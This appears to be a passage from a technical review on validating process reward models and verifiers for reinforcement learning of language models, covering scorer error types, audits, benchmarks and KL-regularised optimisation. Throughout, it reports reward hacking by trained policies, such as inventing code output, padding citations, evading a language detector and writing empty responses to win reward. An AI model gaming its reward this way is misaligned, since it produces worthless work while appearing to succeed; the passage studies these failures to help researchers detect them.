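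One result contradicts the usual claim that false positives do more damage. Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) added random errors of both kinds to training on GSM8K and found false negatives more damaging, according to a brief summary in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026). High success rates may explain this result, since many models solve most GSM8K problems and random false negatives should do more damage when success rates are high.

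Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with unit tests. They flipped every test result for every attempt in a random share e of the groups of attempts. Flipping a group reverses all its advantages, so the average advantage is 1 − 2e times the true one, or 60% of it when e is 0.2. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with exact rewards scored 0.890, roughly the share of tests its programs passed. The model's score stayed within 1 point of that when trained with up to 20% of groups flipped, and within about 2 points with 30% flipped. With 40% flipped, its best score was 8 points lower than with exact rewards.

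Other papers cite this work as evidence that reinforcement learning tolerates 15% noise, but Plesner and colleagues say they have not established a general threshold. At 20% noise, their 95% interval runs from 2.9 points below the exact-reward result to 1.8 points above it.

Another experiment varied the rates of false positives and false negatives separately, but it can't show which is worse. A false-positive event made every attempt in a group pass, and a false-negative event made every attempt fail. Either way, every attempt in the group got the same result, so GRPO had nothing to learn from.

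### Errors that a policy can learn

Real scorers make the same errors repeatedly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that a weak set of code tests accepts wrong programs for the same tasks throughout training, so the errors don't average out as random ones do.

Egashira and colleagues studied such errors by adding rules to an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. Their two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, started at about 20% accuracy and reached 90% with the unmodified checker.

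| Rule added to the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Accept 20% of wrong answers, or reject 50% of right ones, at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Reject right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Reject right answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accept wrong answers that are close | Early plateau |
| Accept any response containing "Certainly" | Early plateau |
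| Accept any response containing "python" | Collapse to near zero |

At first, the rule against English rejected nearly every correct answer. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to get past the language detector by repeating English words. Both could then improve at arithmetic. When the checker accepted close answers, almost every wrong answer passed by about step 50, so becoming more accurate earned the policy little extra reward.

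The two keywords had different effects because the policy changed its responses in different ways to include them. To include "Certainly", it put the word in front of otherwise normal working. To include "python", it wrote imitation code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a pattern, which is the average true advantage of the attempts that contain it. Suppose one attempt in a group of four is right, with a true advantage of +1.73, and each wrong attempt has −0.58. A pattern that appears in the right attempt and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.58 in this group. A pattern that appears only in two wrong ones has −0.58.

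They repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if its conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases usually died out if their conditional advantage was negative, but could spread and cause a plateau if it was positive.

An evaluator can apply this to a PRM by grouping its false positives into patterns, such as restatements or padding, then measuring how often the policy produces each pattern and how well the attempts containing it actually perform. I would not rely on rare harmful patterns disappearing. In the PURE experiments, replies such as "Happy Birthday" were presumably very rare at first, but they became dominant late in training.

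Lowering a checker's overall false-positive rate can make the trained policy worse. Egashira and colleagues took a checker that accepted answers close to the right one and restricted it to close answers on one side of it. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the policies ended up worse, apparently because the new rule pushed them toward consistent over- or underestimates.

Using the exact checker once every 10 steps mostly turned the plateaus into delays, but only slightly slowed the collapse. The checker prevented the collapse when used every other step. This uneven benefit fits the mixed results of adding a small share of verified answers to PRM training.

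Persistent false negatives can also limit a policy that has no other way to produce a correct answer the checker accepts. A model can avoid some false negatives by switching languages, but not those from a checker that rejects every correct solution to a problem. When *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) added coding problems whose tests were unverified or rejected the official solution, the policy stopped improving early. The paper's hypothesis is that the policy abandoned correct algorithms and then lacked them on similar test problems.

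Plesner and colleagues also trained policies on the verdicts of two language models, which judged whether code would pass its tests. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, but the smaller one accepted more failures. The policy trained on the larger judge reached 0.871, while the policy trained on the smaller judge peaked at 0.704 and then declined, even as its rewards from the judge kept rising. The second policy seems to have exploited the judge's false positives, although there was only one run per judge and the judges differed in other ways.

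### Auditing selection error and direction

Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which they could measure a scorer's errors before training and the true quality of every attempt during training. In this task, a set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. The features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can check them all. For each decision, the program finds every minimal sufficient reason, a smallest set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take.

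A language model then explains the decision in a few sentences. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to a minimal reason, and recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers. The true reward is the harmonic mean of the two, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. In one logged explanation, three of the eight cited features belonged to a minimal reason, so its precision was 0.375. Its recall was 1 and its true reward was 0.55.

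They made seven flawed scorers, each with a fault that practical scorers might have:

- The outcome-only scorer checks just the decision.
- The sufficiency scorer checks how nearly the cited features fix the decision.
- The recall-only scorer ignores precision.
- The noisy scorer randomly changes which features count as cited.
- The coarse scorer can't distinguish between features of the same group.
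- The outdated scorer lacks one of the access rules.
- The language-model judge decides which features the explanation cites.

Before training, each scorer was tested on explanations with known citations, including precise, padded and irrelevant ones. Selection error is the probability that the scorer prefers the truly worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. It equals one minus pairwise accuracy, which is like step-ordering accuracy but compares whole outputs. A second measure, the average of the score minus the true reward, is positive when the scorer is optimistic and negative when it is pessimistic.

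They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with rewards from each scorer, comparing attempts within groups as GRPO does. The model's true reward on held-out cases was 0.731 before training and reached 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs with exact rewards. Where the table gives two values, they come from two random seeds.

| Scorer | Selection error | Average gap | Steps with a learning signal | Final true reward | Pattern |
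|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 55%, 66% | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 50% | 0.692 | Padding |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 9% | 0.714 | Starvation |
| 5% noise | 0.080 | −0.027 | 100% | 0.821 | Dilution |
| 15% noise | 0.192 | −0.060 | 100% | 0.678, 0.648 | Dilution |
| 30% noise | 0.351 | −0.117 | 100% | 0.641 | Dilution |
| Outdated rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 89%, 97% | 0.875, 0.840 | Little or no harm |
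| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 94%, 92% | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 83% | 0.865 | Little or no harm |

The sufficiency and recall-only scorers don't penalise irrelevant citations, so the policy added them to its explanations. In one sufficiency run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. The explanations didn't get longer, so a check on length would have missed the problem.

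The outcome-only scorer gave the policy little to learn from, because nearly every attempt stated the right decision and so all the attempts in a group usually got the same reward. Noise weakened the signal but left some at every step. The outdated and coarse scorers gave wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations in the right order.

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the true reward lost compared with exact-reward training, and fit this relation:

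damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic scorers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. By this estimate, optimistic scorers do 2.3 times as much damage per unit of ranking error that reaches the policy. The proposed explanation is that an optimistic scorer gives the policy a bad behaviour to aim for, while a pessimistic one mainly wastes signal.

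This asymmetry depends on weighting by the share of steps with a signal. The recall-only scorer and the scorer with 15% noise had almost the same selection error, but the pessimistic noise did slightly more damage (0.193 and 0.223, against 0.179). Without the weighting, the fitted slopes for the same points are about 0.60 for optimistic scorers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, which reverses the order. It would be wrong to conclude from the first set of runs alone that optimistic scorers generally reduce reward more.

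The replication, which used different training software, supports the asymmetry better. The recall-only scorer caused damage of 0.122, while 15% noise caused only 0.018 and 0.012 in two runs. The fitted coefficients were 0.565 and 0.175, a ratio of 3.2, but the ratio's 95% interval is 1.0 to 10.5.

The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency scorer's average damage was 0.218 in the original runs, but its damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in 10 comparisons with the new software. In one case, the original formula predicted 0.311, but the actual damage was 0.084. Arunkumar and colleagues tested possible causes, including the number of trained parameters and the numerical precision, but none explained the gap. The audit can therefore help rank scorers by risk, but it can't predict how much reward a policy will lose.

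The sufficiency scorer also did more damage when the policy was more competent. It did almost none to a weak version of a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, but when the same model had longer initial training on examples, it lost 0.087 from training with the scorer. A pilot run with a small or weak policy could therefore make a scorer look safer than it is.

The language-model judge's results give some reason for optimism about learned scorers. It had a selection error of 0.09, and training on it ended at 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for exact rewards. The direction of its error was less clear, because its scores were too high on the policy's first attempts (0.884 against a true 0.731) but too low on average in the audit. Since the direction can differ between sets of outputs, it should be measured on outputs like those the policy will produce.

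That single run isn't enough to show that 0.09 is a safe level. The judge also had a narrow task, since it only identified cited features and a program did the rest of the scoring. All the experiments used models of about 4 billion parameters or fewer, and many of the scorers had only one or two runs.

Overall scores can also hide the damage. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the trained models on explanations of real access rules, the model trained on the sufficiency scorer still cited nearly every feature. It had the highest average score of the six models tested, 0.779, because its recall of 0.965 made up for its poor precision.

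### When a false acceptance is final

Even random false positives do serious harm if the policy can't go back to an earlier step. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots with PPO on tasks divided into steps. When a vision-language model labels a step as finished, the robot receives a bonus and the system switches to the reward for the next step.

To test the effect of wrong decisions, researchers replaced the model's errors with artificial ones. With no errors, the trained robots succeeded in 94.0% of attempts. When the system wrongly accepted 30% of incomplete steps, success fell to 21.8%. When it wrongly rejected 30% of completed steps, success was still 66.0%.

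The difference comes largely from repeated checks. If errors are independent, the chance of wrongly rejecting a finished step three times in a row is under 3%, but the chance of wrongly accepting an unfinished step at least once in ten checks is 97%. A single wrong acceptance moves the robot on too early. In another experiment on the same kind of task, checking every 128 time steps instead of every 16 raised the success rate from 12.7% to 31.4%.

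*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also found that false positives were worse than false negatives for a PPO agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It compared against an agent that got no reward for following instructions, which the paper treats as the extreme case of false negatives.

These results apply most directly to a PRM that controls when an agent may start the next subtask or collect a one-off bonus. If a PRM only scores lines of text, the policy can still correct a mistake after a false positive.

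### Reward type and optimiser

A noise rate means little unless we know what it applies to. Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 15% of groups. Arunkumar and colleagues changed each of ten features with a 15% probability, so about 80% of explanations had at least one wrong feature. It is not surprising that the noise did little harm in the first study and a lot in the second.

The unit flipped also mattered in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. At a rate of 10%, the 8-billion-parameter model's final score was 0.883 when they flipped whole groups, 0.863 when they flipped each attempt separately and 0.852 when they flipped individual test results. Flipping a whole group reverses the order of its attempts but preserves the size of the differences between them, while separate flips scramble the order. A PRM that scores steps or attempts one at a time is more likely to scramble the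 order, so results for flipped groups are a poor guide to how much error is acceptable in a PRM.

The optimiser can matter more than the scorer. In an early set-up, Arunkumar and colleagues used smaller groups, a higher learning rate and no limit on the size of an update. Training with 15% noise collapsed to a true reward of 0.083, compared with 0.678 for the same seed under the final settings. Training on exact rewards also collapsed with one seed, to 0.401. An evaluator who doesn't run training on exact or well-verified rewards under the same settings could easily blame the scorer for instability caused by the optimiser.

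## Validating a model on data from the process that produced it

To measure a PRM's errors, an evaluator needs labels that are right where the PRM is wrong. Most developers set aside some of their labelled attempts, train on the rest, and test the PRM on the held-out attempts. This shows whether the PRM merely memorised its training examples, but it can't reveal a fault that the training and test labels share, because a PRM that reproduces the fault is scored as correct.

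### What a held-out split misses

Suppose a held-out set has 1,000 steps, of which 200 are unsound. The labels come from Monte Carlo rollouts and are correct except for 60 unsound steps, which are marked sound because the policy corrected the mistakes later in the rollouts. A PRM that reproduces the labels exactly scores 100% on this set but accepts 30% of the unsound steps. A PRM that judges every step correctly disagrees with 60 labels and scores 94%. A developer who chooses the PRM with the higher score gets the worse detector, and more held-out data from the same process would only increase their confidence in it.

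A separate estimate of how often the labels are wrong puts bounds on the PRM's true error rate. Let a be the share of wrong labels and d the share of steps on which the PRM disagrees with the step's label. If the labels are yes-or-no, the true error rate is between |a − d| and a + d. In the example, a is 0.06. The copying PRM has d = 0, so its error rate is exactly 6%. The better PRM has d = 0.06, so its error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 12%, and the evaluator still has to check some of its scores directly.

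That check needs a large sample because most steps are sound. A random sample of 100 steps would contain about 20 unsound ones. If the PRM accepted 30% of those, the 95% margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 320 unsound steps, or about 1,600 steps in all.

Training and test data can share four things, each of which hides a different fault.

| What they share | Fault the test can miss | Remedy |
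|---|---|---|
| The problems | The PRM remembers a problem or its answer | Problems from another source |
| The policy that wrote the attempts | The PRM misjudges mistakes that this policy rarely makes | Attempts by the policy to be trained |
| The labelling method | The PRM copies the method's errors | Human labels, executed tests or fresh rollouts |
| The model family of the judge | The judge and the PRM overlook the same mistakes | People, or a judge from another family |

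A random split of the attempts usually leaves all four in common. Splitting by problem removes only the first.

### Monte Carlo labels err in both directions

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares Monte Carlo labels with human labels on part of the PRM800K test set. Seven Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each generated rollouts, and a step was labelled correct if any of a model's rollouts from it reached the right answer. The labels matched the human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps. In PRM800K as a whole, 73% of steps are correct, so if this part is similar, labelling every step correct would have matched the human labels more often. Using a stronger model didn't fix the problem. The 32-billion-parameter model's labels matched the human ones on 63% of steps, compared with about 66% for the two 1.5-billion-parameter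 mathematics models.

False positives arise when the policy makes a mistake and later corrects it, and false negatives when a step is correct but the policy fails afterwards. PRMs trained on such labels show both faults. In one of the paper's examples, a solution correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23, but the PRM's score drops from 0.91 to 0.40. In another, a solution factors 10,101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime, but the PRM scores that step at 0.89.

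More rollouts reduce one kind of labelling error but increase the other. If the labelling policy recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the step has a 57% chance of getting the hard label "good" with eight rollouts and a 97% chance with 32. If the policy succeeds only 5% of the time from a correct step on a hard problem, the chance that the step gets the label "bad" falls from 66% with eight rollouts to 19% with 32. This helps explain why Xie and colleagues found that Monte Carlo labels differed greatly from human labels regardless of the number of rollouts.

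To correct the labels, they first had a language model read each successful rollout and count it as a failure for the step being labelled if a later step explicitly corrected that step. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 69%. They then trained the PRM in several rounds, replacing a label with the PRM's own score whenever the two differed by more than a threshold. The average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with the raw labels, 44.3 with the corrected ones and 57.4 after the extra rounds.

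In the second stage, the PRM edits the labels it is trained on. Its agreement with the edited labels would rise even if the edits only reinforced its mistakes, so a held-out split of those labels would not test whether the PRM had improved. The gain is credible because it was measured on ProcessBench, which has human labels. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning.

A value function should give credit for the chance of recovering from a mistake, but Monte Carlo labels measure that chance for the labelling policy, and it may be very different for the policy in training. Suppose the labelling policy recovers from the incorrect expansion 5x = 6x − 7 in 60% of rollouts and the policy in training recovers in 10%. A PRM that predicts 0.6 has no error on held-out labels from the labelling policy, but it overestimates the training policy's chance of recovery by 0.5.

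In the example with 481, the PRM is wrong even as a value function. The solution ends with the wrong answer, 484, so its value at that point is zero, but the PRM scores it at 0.59. Finished attempts are therefore an easy way to test any value function, because an answer key gives their true value without rollouts.

### Attempts from the policy, labels from elsewhere

The current policy should write the attempts used to test a PRM, because the PRM's errors matter at the prefixes that policy reaches. The labels should come from a source that doesn't share the PRM's faults, because otherwise the test would be circular.

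For a correctness score, the validation labels can come from a person, a proof checker or an executed test. For a value function, they can come from fresh rollouts of the current policy, provided an answer key, rather than the policy itself, determines which rollouts succeed.

An experiment by Shum and colleagues, who built the SWE-RM reward model for coding agents, bears on the first half of this rule. They trained reward models on attempts by the agent the model would later judge, on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, or on a mixture of both. All labels came from running tests. The table shows how well each model judged the agents' own attempts at SWE-bench Verified.

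| Agent judged | Training attempts | AUC | ECE | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Same agent | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Mixture | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Same agent | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Mixture | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

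Training on the agent's own attempts had almost no advantage in AUC over training on Claude's. Training on a mixture of the two gave the best AUC for both agents, but the worst selection for the Max agent. The source of the problems mattered at least as much as the source of the attempts. On the Flash agent's attempts, a model trained on SWE-rebench problems had an AUC of 0.814, and one trained on SWE-Gym problems had 0.776.

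These results suggest that a reward model can learn from many policies' attempts if the labels are sound. They don't weaken the case for testing on the policy's own attempts, because Shum and colleagues tested every model in the table that way. They also don't show which training set is best for reinforcement learning, because none of these models supplied the reward in a training run.

Another of their experiments, which varied the ratio of successes to failures in the training data, shows how testing on data from the same process could hide a fault. With one success to eight failures, the ECE was 0.349 on the Flash agent's attempts and 0.541 on the Max agent's. With two successes to one failure, it was 0.080 and 0.121. Only 11% of attempts in the first mix succeed, while the two agents succeed 52% and 67% of the time. A model that learns this low success rate will score the agents' attempts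 too low, but its scores could have looked well calibrated on a held-out split with the same 11% of successes.

### Should the reward model and the policy be related?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models that score whole responses to general requests. For each prompt, the reward model has to pick the right response out of four. Most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, and the team checked them for overlap with twenty common evaluations. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection.

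The benchmark was much less informative about training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models in PPO, each time starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, roughly level with a comparison model at 60.3. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different lineage or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did not improve the policy at all.

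"Lineage" has a narrow meaning here, since the mismatched reward models included some built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 but differs in its later training. The mismatch probably mattered because these reward models were less reliable on the kind of text the Tulu policy writes, though the experiment doesn't establish this. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

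This finding doesn't mean that the judge used for validation should also come from the policy's family. A reward model may need exposure to the policy's style to score its outputs accurately, but a judge that shares the reward model's ancestry may also share its blind spots, which validation is meant to find.

Shared lineage isn't always an advantage in training. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, rewarded a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy for writing text to which a separate model, the verifier, assigned high probability. When the verifier was a copy of the policy, the trained policy won 63% of comparisons with the untrained one, counting ties as half. It won 70% with a Gemma verifier and 56% with a randomly initialised one.

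The Gemma model was also larger than any of the Qwen verifiers, so its advantage may come from greater ability rather than its family. A larger Qwen verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, brought no further gain. Language models judged all the comparisons. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule for or against shared lineage, so an evaluator has to test the particular reward model on the particular policy's attempts.

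### Auditing the labels

Many developers now use a language model to label steps, so they need to know whether its labels are right. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) checked this in two ways. Their system trains an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents over several turns. They used QwQ-32B to label 109,664 of the agent's steps as good or bad, then trained the PRM on those labels.

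In the first check, the research team labelled the steps of 50 attempts by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of them. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. QwQ-32B called 64% of all steps good, and two labellers who each guessed "good" at that rate would agree 54% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If the team, like QwQ-32B, called 64% of steps good, 84% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.65. The system's developers did the human labelling, using the same criteria as QwQ-32B. The check therefore shows that QwQ-32B mostly followed the criteria, but not that the criteria are right.

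In the second check, Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled 500 steps using the same criteria. Claude was a useful choice because QwQ-32B and the agent are both Qwen models. The two labellers agreed on 81% of steps, with a kappa of 0.61, but agreement varied greatly by type of step.

| Type of step | Steps checked | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
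| Reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

The kappas from this second check measure agreement between two language models, because no people took part. The high figure for answers is unsurprising, since the labelling prompt included the correct answer. The kappa for reasoning steps is based on only 50 steps, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.40, so the two models may have agreed on steps no more often than they would by chance.

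Kim and colleagues reply that judging whether a thought adds useful information is subjective, and that reasoning steps are a small part of the audit. Reasoning steps also make up only 0.5% of the training labels, so low agreement on them does little harm to this system. It would be far more serious for a mathematics PRM, where nearly every step is reasoning. An audit should therefore report agreement separately for each type of step and focus most on the types the PRM will score most often.

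When two labellers give yes-or-no labels, exactly one is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. For QwQ-32B and Claude, this lower bound is about 10% overall and 22% for reasoning steps. Their agreement rate doesn't give an upper bound, because both can make the same mistake.

One of the paper's results is partly circular. Kim and colleagues found that 40.3% of correct answers rested on at least one flawed step when the policy was trained on preferences that reflected final answers alone, and 26.8% when the preferences also reflected the PRM's verdicts. But QwQ-32B identified the flawed steps using the same criteria that had produced the PRM's training labels. QwQ-32B wasn't told which system had written each attempt, which prevents it from favouring one system but doesn't remove errors it shares with the PRM. If QwQ-32B wrongly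 approves some kind of step, the PRM learns to approve it, the policy learns to write it, and the measured rate of flaws falls.

Across five sets of questions, the PRM raised the share of exactly correct answers from 32.7% to 34.5%. This gain is smaller, but the labeller's opinions can't have inflated it.

### ProcessBench and PRMBench

Public benchmarks give developers step labels that their own process did not produce. *ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems at four difficulty levels, with human labels marking the first error, if any, in each. Half of the solutions at each level have a correct final answer. Among those, the share with a faulty step was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. On hard problems, labels based only on the final answer therefore miss many faulty steps, and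 this includes labels derived from rollouts.

*PRMBench* (2025) scores PRMs separately on simplicity (which includes noticing redundant steps), soundness, and sensitivity to subtle faults such as missing conditions. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, it has more than 6,000 problems and 80,000 step labels. Redundancy is worth testing separately because policies have learned to earn reward by restating the problem.

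PRMBench is built from PRM800K, so it is not an independent test of PRMs trained on that dataset. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) therefore excludes all such models from its PRMBench comparison. Before relying on any public benchmark, an evaluator should check where its problems and solutions came from. The survey also lists step-level tests for other kinds of work, including images with human-labelled errors and agents that navigate websites. These tests matter because a PRM may not transfer to a new kind of work. When Kim and colleagues used a mathematics PRM and a general-purpose PRM to choose among their search agent's attempts, the selections got worse as the number of attempts grew and often fell below a simple majority vote.

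ProcessBench is limited evidence about training, even for mathematics. It tests only correctness up to the first error, not recovery or value. Other models wrote its solutions, and its even split between right and wrong answers won't match a particular policy's mix. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 for a PRM trained on labels that a program inferred without annotators. The score clearly shows that the PRM fails at finding errors, but it is weaker evidence of how useful the PRM would be as a baseline.

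The usual scoring rule adds another difficulty because it treats the first step scoring below 0.5 as the predicted error. Suppose a PRM gives every sound step 0.45 and every unsound step 0.2. It ranks them perfectly, but the rule flags an error in every flawless solution, so the PRM's F1 is zero. GRPO would subtract the group average, so it would not matter that the scores are low overall.

Results from training runs confirm that ProcessBench F1 is a weak predictor of how well a PRM works in training. The PRM that Gadetsky and colleagues trained without labels has an average F1 of only 48, well below that of the PRM in the PURE experiments, yet policies trained on it alone were less prone to reward hacking. A high F1 shows that a PRM can find mistakes in other models' solutions, which is only part of what training requires. A very low F1 is still worth explaining before training starts.

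### When no independent label exists

Some tasks, such as writing mathematical proofs, have no answer key, and few experts can check the work by hand. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a language model that writes proofs and another that verifies them, where improvements in each are used to train the other. A further check, called meta-verification, examines whether the problems the verifier reports are real, and it greatly reduced the number of invented problems. The developers then used more computation for verification so that they could label harder proofs without human annotators.

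Meta-verification checks the problems a verifier reports, so it mainly addresses false alarms and can't catch flaws the verifier overlooks. Repeated verification can catch those flaws only if the misses are independent. If a verifier misses each flaw 30% of the time at random, four attempts will all miss it less than 1% of the time. But if it always misses the same 30% of flaws, repeating the check doesn't help. Automatic labels would then train the next verifier to miss the same flaws, so even a largely automatic process needs an occasional sample of expert labels, especially for proofs that have passed every check.

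The unsupervised PRM is a more extreme case. Gadetsky and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained it on that model's judgements of where the errors were. The score they used as the training objective sometimes rose when the model marked the first step as wrong in every solution, or found no errors in any of them, so they had to add a penalty for both patterns.

The objective was also a poor guide for choosing training settings. In the run that scored highest on it, the PRM became almost completely certain of its predictions by step 400, which the researchers regarded as a sign of overfitting.

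The final result is convincing because the tests used information that the training did not. Gadetsky and colleagues checked the PRM against human labels on ProcessBench and against known answers in selection and reinforcement learning. Their approach suggests that when independent labels are scarce, it is sensible to keep them for validation and train on cheaper ones.

A follow-up experiment shows how much a PRM's faults depend on its labels. Qwen2.5-7B learned to write empty or nearly empty responses when trained on the PRM with human labels, and to write one correct opening step and stop when trained on the unsupervised PRM. The researchers then trained a third PRM by the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised PRM. The empty responses didn't return, and the policy instead learned to put its whole solution into a single long step. They conclude that the type of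 hacking comes mainly from the pattern of the labels, and less from the training method. Testing the PRM on held-out labels with the same pattern could not have revealed the problem.

Independent labels wouldn't always have helped either. One hacked response only states a plan to isolate x and restates the inequality 2|x| + 7 < 17. The PRM scored it at 0.97, and a human judging correctness would have agreed, since nothing in it is false. The response's fault is that it has no answer, which an evaluator would notice only by treating it as a finished attempt. A validation set should therefore include complete attempts with known outcomes as well as labelled steps.

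Even when the outcome is unknown, an evaluator can make cases whose labels are certain. Deleting the second half of a sound solution, changing a number in a correct step, and repeating a line five times each produce an attempt that should not score higher than the original. These cases need no annotator or model to label them, but they test only for faults that someone has already thought of.

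## Robustness when a policy optimises against the score

Tests of discrimination, calibration and step ordering all use a fixed collection of attempts, but training shifts the policy towards whatever attempts the PRM scores highest. If the PRM greatly overrates a rare kind of attempt, the error barely affects the test results, but the policy may learn to produce mostly attempts of that kind.

### How training multiplies a rare error

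Many training methods penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] over outputs y sampled from the trained policy π. It is zero if the two policies are identical. Training then tries to maximise

average score − b × KL divergence

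where b is the strength of the pull towards the reference policy. This problem has an exact solution, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use as an idealised form of reinforcement learning. The best policy for a prompt gives each output the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / b) / Z

Here r(y) is the output's score, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

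Suppose 0.1% of the reference policy's outputs are worthless but score 1, while the rest are worth 0.5 and score 0.5. The worthless outputs score 0.5 higher, so their odds rise by a factor of exp(0.5 / b), which is 1.6 at b = 1 and about 22,000 at b = 0.05.

| Policy | KL divergence | Share of worthless outputs | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
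| Best at b = 1 | 0.0002 | 0.2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best at b = 0.1 | 0.5 | 13% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Best at b = 0.05 | 6.4 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A static test would barely detect the fault. On the reference policy's outputs, the average error is only 0.001, and a random sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no worthless ones.

Even rarer faults can become common if the pull toward the original policy, b, is weak. With the same score gap of 0.5, worthless outputs make up half of the best policy's outputs if they originally had a probability of about exp(−0.5 / b). This probability is 1 in 22,000 at b = 0.05 and 1 in 485 million at b = 0.025.

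The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Real runs stop earlier, and a policy can learn only from outputs that it samples. It would almost never sample an exploit with a probability of 1 in 485 million, although it could get there gradually if the outputs along the way also scored well. An exploit with a probability of 0.1% would appear about 100 times in the first 100,000 samples, so the policy could learn it without those intermediate steps.

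An evaluator is more likely to find such a fault by scoring very many outputs and labelling only those with the highest scores. Among 100,000 outputs in the example, about 100 worthless ones would score highest, so labelling the top 20 would expose the problem. This works only if the reference policy already produces outputs that trigger the fault.

Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that, for scores between 0 and 1, the reward model's average error under the trained policy is at most C times its root-mean-square error on the distribution it was trained on. If that distribution consists of the reference policy's outputs to the same prompts, C is the square root of the average of (π(y) / π_ref(y))² over those outputs. In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.032. At b = 0.05, C is 30, so the bound is 0.96, which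 equals the actual average error.

A low test error therefore guarantees a low error in training if C stays small. But C depends on how training changes the policy, so an evaluator can't calculate it from a static test. Without a limit on C, any test error above zero is compatible with complete failure. For instance, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 could come from one output in 10,000 that is worthless but scores 1. *PoEM* (2026) makes a similar point about predicting the results of reinforcement learning from existing policies. It measures coverage, or how well those policies account for the reward on a calibration set, and warns that a rare exploit missing from the set can dominate the prediction error without changing the coverage.

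Limiting the KL divergence from the reference policy protects much better against scoring errors when scores have a firm upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if extreme overestimates are common enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and becoming no more useful. Suppose an output scores 1,000 and the reference policy produces it once in a million attempts. A policy that produces it once in 1,000 attempts raises its average score by about 1, at a KL divergence of only 0.006.

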